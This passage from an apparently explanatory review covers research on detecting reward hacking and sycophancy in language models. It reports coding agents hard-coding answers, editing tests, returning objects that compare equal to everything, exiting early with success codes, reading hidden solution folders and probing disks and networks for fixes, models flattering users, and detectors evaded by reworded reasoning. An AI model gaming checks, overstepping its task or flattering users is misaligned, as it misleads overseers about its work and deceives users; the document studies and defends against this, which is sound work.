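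The division between spiky and smooth corruption is too simple here, because the reward may vary smoothly across exploiting answers even when they form a separate group in the representation. Identifying that group requires evidence about which answers are genuine, since how the answers are arranged doesn't show which group contains the exploits. In the coding sample, exploits outnumber genuine answers by about 150 to 1, so a method that flagged the smaller group would flag the genuine answers.

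The comparison includes only two genuine coding answers, too few to establish how well the groups separate. If the sample is representative, a reward above the threshold is alone strong evidence of code gaming, since 303 of the 305 answers above it were exploits.

A balanced test of 500 genuine and 500 exploiting answers, all with high scores, gives better evidence. The reward model gave the genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and the exploiting answers 0.89. The Auditor gave them average probabilities of being genuine of 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

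Some of this separation may reflect who wrote the answers. The genuine examples came from the preference dataset and the exploits came from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have learned to recognise the Hacker's style. The second stage is some evidence against this, because the Auditor reduced exploitation by a newly trained model without making that model much less useful.

Beigi and colleagues also checked whether the Auditor had merely learned the preference direction that helped select its training examples. A simple test of that direction had an average AUROC of 0.64, which fell to 0.43 on answers chosen to make the direction misleading. The Auditor's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on the same answers, which is evidence against that shortcut. However, 0.64 is surprisingly low if the groups separate along this direction as clearly as they seem to in the published plot.

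The reported accuracy varies between tests. For sycophancy, the Auditor misclassified 6.8% of genuine answers and 8.6% of exploits in one test of high-scoring answers. These error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the reported AUROC is 0.82, so the two results must come from different sets of answers.

Beigi and colleagues interpret the 26%, 40% and 42% in the table as a growing subgroup that separates from the rest. These shares would also fit a gradual shift in every answer. If answers follow a bell curve and 5% of them lie beyond a boundary, moving every answer one standard deviation towards it raises that share to 26% without forming a separate group. Researchers would need to examine the shape of the whole distribution to tell these explanations apart.

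Training an Auditor on examples of one exploit helps it detect some others. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

The method is also less suited to errors in the preference data, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. If raters consistently prefer agreeable answers, the direction from rejected to preferred answers includes agreement. A more agreeable answer from the Hacker then has a high C and a low suspicion score. Checking true performance can remove some agreeable but wrong answers from the genuine examples, but only for tasks where it can be measured.

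### Removing a direction

When labelled examples reveal a single direction, researchers can remove it from the reward without training an auditor. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for length bias. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions. They then subtracted the average internal vector of the concise solutions from that of the longer ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a length direction p. Removing it changes an answer's vector to

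h′ = h − (p·h)p,

and a linear score to

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

The second equation shows that the score loses its slope along p, whether positive or negative. This matters because length bias can run in either direction. An older reward model favoured long solutions, while several newer ones, trained to avoid that bias, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced both problems. In the older model, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

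The same approach worked poorly for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. In these models, the direction representing agreement also carried information about whether an answer was right.

Labelled directions can also come from the model being trained rather than the reward model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) finds a direction associated with reward hacking in a language model's activations, and lowers the reward of runs that score high along it. The model was learning Countdown, an arithmetic game in which it could use a shortcut called peeking. Discarding prohibited runs did not reliably stop it from learning the shortcut. Models trained with the penalty peeked on at most 0.4% of chess puzzles, which were not part of this training.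 They solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly when the direction came from the model being trained, and 71% when it came from a frozen copy of the original model.

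## Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Developers often reward it for passing a set of tests, although they want a program that works on every valid input. An agent that can't solve the problem may still be able to get the reward by copying the expected outputs from the test file into its program, or by editing the test file so that any answer passes.

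*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a subtler exploit. A Python test usually compares the program's output with an expected value, and Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new type of object. A program that returns an object defined as equal to everything passes every such comparison without calculating anything.

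### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often agents use such tricks and how well three kinds of check catch them. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each one, the agent got a folder with the problem, a solution template, the tests and the script that runs them, and it could change any of these files. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

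Nine of the problems, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous, had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. An honest solution to some of these problems has almost no chance of passing. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent showed each behavior.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
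| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited tests, sound problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution passes many of the tests but does not solve the problem. For example, it might search every possibility for small inputs and always return 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but do not count it as reward hacking. The rates for ambiguous problems are rough, since each problem accounts for 11 percentage points, but they are very different from the rates for sound problems.

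The held-out tests gave mixed results. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests, because those tests came from the same incomplete collection. The method also relies on hacks passing the visible tests, but two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions to sound problems failed some of them.

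Checking for changes to the test files mostly caught cleanup. About five times, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had already passed. Gabor and colleagues counted one case as a hack because Gemini had edited the script, but its final program was correct.

Model judges detected hacks best. GPT-5 read the problem and the final program for 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks. It missed two hacks and raised three false alarms, and four of these five errors involved ambiguous problems. People reviewed every submission that any check had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so a hack that escaped every check could have gone uncounted.

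Contest programs are short, and Gabor and colleagues expect judges to struggle with larger projects. *BenchShield* (2026) supports this. In its test, a language model read 40 agent runs and judged whether each was a hack, without seeing records of how the scores were produced. It was right 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A transcript shows what an agent tried, but it may not show whether that affected the score.

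### Newer rates

Newer models rarely hack EvilGenie's problems. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 EvilGenie samples each, and none hacked more than 2% of them. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the problem and only a hack can pass, the same four models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks.

Roth and colleagues also built a benchmark that needs no judge. They put the solution and the tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder named "admin" and automatically logged any access to those files. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent opened or used them.

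| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

These rates leave out every other kind of hack, so the true totals could be higher. But some of the behaviour in the first column is fairly mild. A notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. The rates with a warning are better evidence of deliberate hacking.

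How often a model hacks on one benchmark is a poor guide to how often it hacks on another. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on their own benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) checked whether coding agents tried to find a published solution. The 20 tasks came from Linux and two other large open-source projects, whose later versions contain the fixes. Gui removed those versions from the agents' copies and blocked the internet, so a search could not succeed, but nearly every model still searched. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often use an old copy of a project and that the fix might still be stored in it. It then looked through the project's hidden files, tried the network and searched the rest of the disk.

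Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with one flagged action that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui's broad definition includes listing standard system folders, which programmers do for many reasons. The attempts also can't be detected from the reward, because a failed search followed by an honest solution gets the same score as an honest solution alone.

Both studies found more hacking on harder tasks. Difficulty also determines whether a hack's reward differs from the rewards of similar attempts.

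### When a pass is a local outlier

Suppose an agent makes many attempts at one problem, and we treat these attempts as neighbours. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so a hack that passes gets exactly the same reward as an honest success. Let h be the share of attempts that hack, and assume that every hack passes. If a share s of the honest attempts also pass, the overall pass rate is

p = h + (1 − h)s.

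With many attempts, the z-test from geostatistics gives a pass a score of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure a score of −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The test flags scores above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Attempts that hack | Honest attempts that pass | Score of a pass | Score of a failure | Share of passes that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | 4% |
| 2% | 1% | 5.7 | −0.2 | 67% |
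| 2% | 0% | 7.0 | −0.1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.3 | −3.0 | 100% |

A hack doesn't stand out among honest passes on a problem of moderate difficulty, but it stands out clearly on an impossible one. On a very hard problem, hacks and rare honest successes both stand out, and a third of the flagged attempts would be real solutions. The same problem arises at the gridworld cliff, where an accurate reward changes abruptly. Treating these solutions as hacks would be a serious mistake in training, because rare honest successes are what the developers most want to reinforce.

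The last row shows masking, which occurs when most attempts are hacks, so a hack's reward is similar to its neighbours' and the test flags the honest failures instead. The ImpossibleBench results are close to this stage. If a model hacks 90% of its attempts at an impossible task, comparing rewards would flag the 10% that did not hack. We still know that every pass is a hack, but only because the designers made the task impossible.

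Training tends to move a problem from the third row to the fourth. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training method generates 16 attempts at each problem and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, which is effectively a local difference. Attempts above the average become more likely. If one attempt in 16 hacks an impossible problem, its difference is 15/16 of the reward for passing, while each honest failure has a difference of −1/16. The hack is therefore easiest to spot when training reinforces it most strongly. That reinforcement soon removes the contrast, so a monitor that compares rewards would have to act early.

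Comparing attempts by code similarity would not avoid these problems. Changing one character can break a correct program, so true reward can differ as sharply between two nearly identical programs as between the answers 42 and 43 to a math problem.

A better comparison is between the same program's results on visible and hidden tests. A program that stores the expected answers passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, even if many other attempts do the same. The heuristic solutions in EvilGenie show that hidden tests help only if they don't share the visible tests' flaws.

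### Detectors that use other signals

Because the reward carries so little information, researchers look for hacks in what the agent writes and in the model's internal calculations. Belenky and colleagues embed whole runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use Representational Effective Theory (RET) to follow a model's internal state as it writes. Wang and colleagues use Gradient Fingerprints, the gradient directions described earlier in the formatting case.

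| Detector | What it embeds | Labelled hacks needed? | How the test differed from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run encoder | All the messages, commands and outputs in a run | Yes, from real runs | New tasks, with no type of hack held out |
| RET monitor | The model's internal state at each token | Yes, in invented examples | Later version of the model, same three exploits |
| Gradient Fingerprints | The gradient direction for a piece of reasoning | Not in advance, but someone must inspect 16 examples per cluster | Clusters made afresh for each loophole |

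None of these tests shows that a detector prepared for one kind of hack can recognise another.

#### Embedding whole runs

Belenky and colleagues trained their encoder on *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset with 3,632 exploit runs from 331 environments. The agents had instructions to look for exploits, and a language model later rewrote their messages to remove explicit references to hacking. Each run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had been told to hack. The encoder, a small model with 14 million parameters, turns a run into 128 numbers. Training pushes the distance between two runs towards

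(2/3) × (number of labels on which they differ).

A hack by an agent told to hack and an ordinary success both earn the reward but differ on the other two labels, so they should end up a distance of 4/3 apart. Hacks gather in one region because of their labels. Inside that region, a hack's neighbours are other rewarded hacks, so a local outlier test would not flag it. A linear classifier can still separate the region from the rest.

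The encoder classifier had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the classifier caught 83% of hacks and the judge caught 71%. These figures come from different test sets. The classifier's 690 runs included 248 by agents that had been told to hack but did not, which made the task harder. On the 442 runs that the judge scored, the classifier's AUROC was 0.965 and it caught 91% of hacks. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the classifier costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge.

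The encoder depends heavily on what the agent says about its plans. Removing the agent's reasoning reduced the encoder's AUROC to 0.621. A version trained without reasoning reached 0.763 but caught only 23% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate. Judges are less affected. In *Terminal Wrench*, removing the agents' comments reduced the judge's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.92, though the share of hacks it caught fell from 82% to 44%. Both methods would have difficulty catching an agent that didn't state its intentions.

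Rewording the reasoning can also hide a hack. Another model rewrote the reasoning in 30 hacks that the encoder had detected, leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder then missed seven of them.

#### Following the model's internal state

Ustaomeroglu and Qu asked whether developers can prepare a detector before a model starts to hack. Their starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, hacked in only 5 of 1,995 answers to programming problems. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning with exploitable tests, it hacked in almost half. The exploits were using an object that compares as equal to everything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and altering the test report. The model's instructions described all three exploits and prohibited them.

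The detector's training data came from a separate language model, which wrote about a thousand examples of reasoning and code. Some used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and some never mentioned one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed these examples to the starting model and recorded its internal state at every token. RET compresses the history of these states into 128 numbers, together called a macrostate, and learns to predict the next macrostate from the current one. It also uses the examples' labels to train one of the 128 numbers to indicate hacking.

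The detector, applied unchanged to 553 answers from the later version, had an AUROC of 0.995 for individual tokens. It beat two simpler detectors trained on the same examples: a linear classifier and a projection onto the difference between the average hacking state and the average honest state.

The detector flagged a whole answer if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked answers and 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. The results are probably a little optimistic, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu had seen some of the later model's answers when they chose the rule. Still, they show that a detector can keep working when the model changes, at least if the exploits stay the same.

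The effect of training against the detector depended on how it entered the training objective. Reducing the reward for flagged tokens kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the linear classifier worked about as well. Penalising the detector's score directly was less reliable. By the end, the detectors no longer flagged even known hacks that the researchers fed through the model. RET's main detector still ranked hacking tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, so its embedding was still useful even though its threshold was now wrong.

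If agents hack mainly on hard problems, a detector of this kind can score well by recognising hard problems instead of hacks. *HackTrace* (2026), which also reads a model's internal state during code generation, concludes that tests of these detectors must control for which problem the agent is working on. It also recommends labelling hacks by what the agent attempted, regardless of whether it succeeded.

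#### Hacks behind plausible reasoning

Some hacks leave nothing suspicious in the text. Wang and colleagues studied models that received problems with the answer hidden in them, for instance as a problem number. The model could use the hint and still write a normal-looking derivation. On programming problems, a 32-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning had an F1 score of only about 10%, far below Gradient Fingerprints. A stronger model might have done better.

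Wang and colleagues checked the detector by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model then gave a wrong answer, its earlier success had depended on the hint. The check resembles Luo and colleagues' use of edited robot frames. Unlike Gradient Fingerprints, this check requires knowing where the hint is.

The detector's two clusters are far from pure. On programming problems, 55% to 59% of the answers in the supposedly honest cluster passed the hint-replacement check, compared with about 9% in the other. Even so, selecting training examples with the detector raised the model's true accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

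HDBSCAN, a clustering method closer to outlier detection, did worse than splitting the answers into two clusters. It looks for dense groups and can leave isolated points out of them. On mathematics problems at one stage of training, its F1 score was 57%, compared with 75% for the two-cluster split. The hacks were already common enough at that stage to form a group.

### Known hacks and unfamiliar ones

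A classifier trained on known hacks measures how closely a run resembles them, while an outlier test needs no examples of hacking because it measures how much a run differs from its neighbours. If 990 of 1,000 runs return an object that equals everything, a classifier trained on that exploit can flag all 990, while an outlier test would flag some of the other ten. If a single run uses a new trick, the classifier may miss it. The outlier test may find it, but only if the trick makes the run unusual in the features the test compares.

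There is some evidence that protecting against known exploits leaves others in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used RET to adjust the model's internal state whenever the hacking score was high. On 64 problems, the share of answers with one of the three exploits fell from 37.5% to zero. But some answers still used stored outputs. One program ignored its input, counted how many times the tests had called it, and returned prepared answers in the right order. Beigi and colleagues' auditors also transferred poorly between code gaming and other kinds of hack.

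Attempts to discover hacks without labels have had mixed results. Belenky and colleagues tried to find types of hack by clustering runs and having a language model name the clusters. The clusters hardly matched the real split between hacks and honest runs, with agreement of 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A version of RET trained without hacking labels was more promising. Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted its macrostates into 12 groups, two of which contained 93% of the hacking tokens. But 28% of the labelled tokens in those two groups were honest, and they needed labels to identify the groups. They did not test this version as a detector.

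*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) comes closest to an outlier test on coding runs. A language model reads a batch of runs together, lists the positions of the "outliers" and describes any hacking in its own words. It doesn't need a list of known exploits, and it can compare how different agents approached their tasks even when they all earned the same reward. Unlike a purely statistical test, this method relies on the model's prior knowledge of cheating. If almost every run in a batch were a hack, the model would also have few honest runs for comparison.

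## Sycophancy: a small bias spread over many answers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

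OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The model update combined several training changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so how much the user ratings contributed remains uncertain.

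None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. Scores on its standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward. If users prefer agreeable answers, that preference raises both the trial ratings and the reward, so the trial could not serve as an independent check.

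By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over such problems even when user trials look good.

### How training amplifies a small preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how a modest preference for agreement can produce a large change in behaviour. They start from the same rule that Luo and colleagues applied to robot runs, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The optimisation strength is η = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation.

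Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. The new policy reweights the starting model's answers by exp(ηr), so its average of A is E[A·exp(ηr)] / E[exp(ηr)], where E is an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting average E[A] gives the covariance theorem:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(ηr)) / E[exp(ηr)].

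Agreement therefore increases exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(ηr) than the correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and agreement earns a constant 0.5 more reward. The agreeing share after training is

0.3·exp(0.5η) / [0.3·exp(0.5η) + 0.7],

which comes to 41% at strength 1, 54% at strength 2, 76% at strength 4 and 96% at strength 8.

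No answer in this example has an unusual reward. If nothing else affected the scores, a z-test comparing each answer with the rest would give an agreeing answer a z-score of 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Real answers also differ in other ways. If those differences add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 to both groups, the test flags about 6% of agreeing answers and 5% of correcting ones, close to what chance would produce. This variation doesn't change the shares of agreeing answers after training, because it multiplies both groups' averages by the same factor.

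When optimisation is weak, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two averages. The mean reward gap Δ is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. If a share p of the starting answers agree, then

change in agreement ≈ η · p(1 − p) · Δ.

In the example, this predicts an increase of 10.5 percentage points at strength 1, close to the actual 11.4. The factor p(1 − p) is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely unaffected. The effect can still be large under strong optimisation. If only 1% of the starting answers agree, the same bonus raises the share to 1.6% at strength 1 but 36% at strength 8.

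Under the same formula, a change in the mix of rewards could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with false beliefs 0.5 lower than correction, while user ratings score it 1 point higher. With 70% of the weight on the main reward and 30% on user ratings, agreement scores 0.05 lower overall. With 60% and 40%, it scores 0.1 higher. At strength 8, this shift raises the share of answers that agree from 22% to 49%. The numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's description of a main reward signal that held sycophancy in check until other signals diluted it.

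### Rare answers with extreme rewards

The mean gap is a less reliable guide under strong optimisation because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that a few extreme answers can reverse the effect. In the running example, if 1% of the correcting answers score 3, the other corrections score 0 and agreeing answers score 0.5, the mean gap still favours agreement by 0.47. The agreeing share rises to 37% at strength 1, but falls to 19% at strength 2 and 0.2% at strength 4 as the corrections that score 3 gain weight.

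A local outlier test would flag those corrections because they score far above everything else. If a designer then removed them as suspected errors, stronger training would again drive agreement towards 96%. Conversely, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average.

### From raters' choices to reward

Optimisation amplifies a reward gap but does not create it. In RLHF, the gap comes from the human comparisons that train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues focus on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are ln[P/(1 − P)]. The raters' bias, B, is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

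If the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly and the model learns them perfectly, Δ equals B. A gap of 0.5 then means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the example, training at strength 8 turns that 62% preference into 96% agreement.

Real reward models fit the choices imperfectly. Suppose that both the true and the predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and that the predictions are wrong by ε on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that

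Δ ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)].

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a bias of 0.5 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

However, a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive average gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.09 because the bad answers lose so heavily. Training at strength 1 still raises agreement from 30% to 37%, because it almost eliminates the bad answers and favours the more persuasive ones. A negative average therefore offers little reassurance that training won't increase agreement.

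### The gap in public reward models

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added hints of the user's opinion to factual questions. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". Others challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

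The average reward favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across the reward models, including the larger ones, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The answers came from a different language model from the one used to measure the gap, which makes this a reasonable test of the theory. But they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so the result doesn't show that the gap carries over to other reward models.

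Some of the measured gap may come from style. Answers written under instructions to support the user probably sound warmer and more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few of the prompts also have no factual answer. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so answering "blue" is not really an error.

### A slope or a step

Whether this is smooth corruption depends on the embedding. If one direction represents how strongly an answer endorses the user's view, from flat contradiction through hedging to enthusiastic support, the false bonus grows gradually along that direction and neighbouring answers have nearly the same error. The false hill in the gridworld had a similar slope, and the same readings there fitted two different worlds.

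If the embedding instead separates true answers from false ones, the error is a step, zero for the true answers and constant for the false ones. An outlier test can normally detect a step, but in this case the error narrows the gap in reward between the two groups. Suppose a true answer deserves 1 point and a false one deserves 0, but agreement adds 1.5 to the false one. The observed rewards are then 1 and 1.5, which differ by 0.5, while the correct rewards differ by 1. A test that looks for abrupt changes would therefore be more likely to flag the correct rewards than the observed ones.

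*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares a language model's internal directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with a user who is right. In the early layers, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.99, so they are practically the same. In the middle layers, it drops below 0.2. The same sycophantic answer could therefore blend in smoothly in an early layer and look like a local outlier in a middle one.

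*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in models' internal states that fits the pattern of a small bias spread over many answers. Adding it to a model's internal state raised the average sycophancy score on 20 test prompts from 23 to 50 out of 100 in one model and from 22 to 42 in another, but had almost no effect in a third. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers lay further along this direction than the rejected ones on average. The researchers derived the direction from questions about politics, philosophy and research opinions, so it probably represents agreement in general rather than agreement with falsehoods.

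Evidence from reward models suggests that sycophancy is not a simple slope. Fein and colleagues deleted a single direction, but this did not fix sycophancy, and Beigi and colleagues' Auditor could tell many sycophantic answers from genuine ones with the same score. The form of the agreement may also matter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes stock phrases such as "you're right that" from arguments that support the user's belief and omit the evidence against it. A simple penalty may be enough to stop the phrases but not the arguments.

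None of these studies compares the rewards of neighbouring answers, so we don't know whether the error in a working reward model is a gradual slope or a step. The difference matters less for detection than it might seem, because a slope has no edge and a step's edge is misleadingly small. Smoother training would not necessarily help either, because widespread agreement with users could be a maximum that is flat but wrong.

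### Changing only the user's view

A more promising test changes the prompt instead of the answer. In one of their questions, Shapira and colleagues ask whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, which it cannot. The table gives invented rewards for two answers, with a bonus of 1.5 for agreement.

| User's stated view | Reward for "Yes" (false) | Reward for "No" (true) |
|---|---|---|
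| None | 0 | 1 |
| "I think it's yes" | 1.5 | 1 |
| "I think it's no" | 0 | 2.5 |

The second row alone isn't enough to show an error, because someone who didn't know the facts could take "Yes" for the better answer. But the user's opinion has no effect on muscle, so the numbers in each column should be the same. Both columns change by 1.5 when the user agrees with the answer, which shows the bonus. The test works even if every agreeing answer gets the same bonus. Like the edited robot frames of Luo and colleagues, it creates a neighbour that deserves the same reward.

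*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with paired prompts, which posed the same multiple-choice question with and without one extra line, such as "I think the answer is B". The paper measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and called the reduction in this lead when the line was added the push.

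Measuring the push reveals influence that counting changed answers would miss. Suppose a model gives its own answer an 80% probability and the suggested answer 10%, a lead of ln 8, or 2.08. If the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%, the lead falls to 0.22, but the model's own answer is still the more likely of the two.

A good test also needs a control for the words added to the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that writing "One of the listed options is B" made B more likely. This neutral mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Comparing a prompt that states an opinion only with one that has no added text would therefore overstate how much the model defers to that opinion.

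*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses paired framings of the user's opinion to check a reward model built from explicit criteria. The fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the written principles behind the preference labels discouraged it. Penalizing sycophancy reduced the difference between the paired framings, but some difference remained, partly because sycophancy was graded imprecisely.

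Paired prompts work best when the user's view should make no difference to the answer. A holiday suggestion, by contrast, should change if the user says they hate beaches. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's position on questions with known answers, and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

### Labels from outside the preference data

Preference data alone cannot show whether raters chose an agreeable answer because it was agreeable or because the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it in three datasets of human comparisons. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

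The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last two rows give the difference, in percentage points, for two types of claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
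| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was justified because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that deserved correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak and argue that this undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

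A weak preference can still matter after strong optimisation. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36. In the running example, a constant bonus of that size would raise agreement from 30% to 88% at strength 8. This is a rough upper estimate, because the average includes justified agreement and a good reward model would learn to treat valid and invalid claims differently.

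### A penalty for agreement

Once designers can identify agreement with false beliefs, they can subtract a penalty λ from its reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(ηr) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. With the penalty, the agreeing share after training is

p·exp(−ηλ)·m₁ / [p·exp(−ηλ)·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀].

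This equals the starting share p when exp(−ηλ)·m₁ = m₀, so

λ = (1/η) · ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the running example, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5η), so the penalty is 0.5 at every strength. It exactly cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that do not increase agreement, this one stays closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, as measured by KL divergence.

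The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. It is also hard to calculate for every prompt, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This single penalty keeps average agreement at its starting level, though agreement may rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The main difficulty is the agreement detector, which must detect that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, even if only implicitly. Suppose the detector never raises a false alarm but misses a fixed 10% of the agreeing answers, such as those that endorse the belief through selective framing. The missed answers keep their bonus of 0.5. The table shows the resulting agreement.

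| Optimisation strength | No penalty | Perfect detector | Detector that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 41% |
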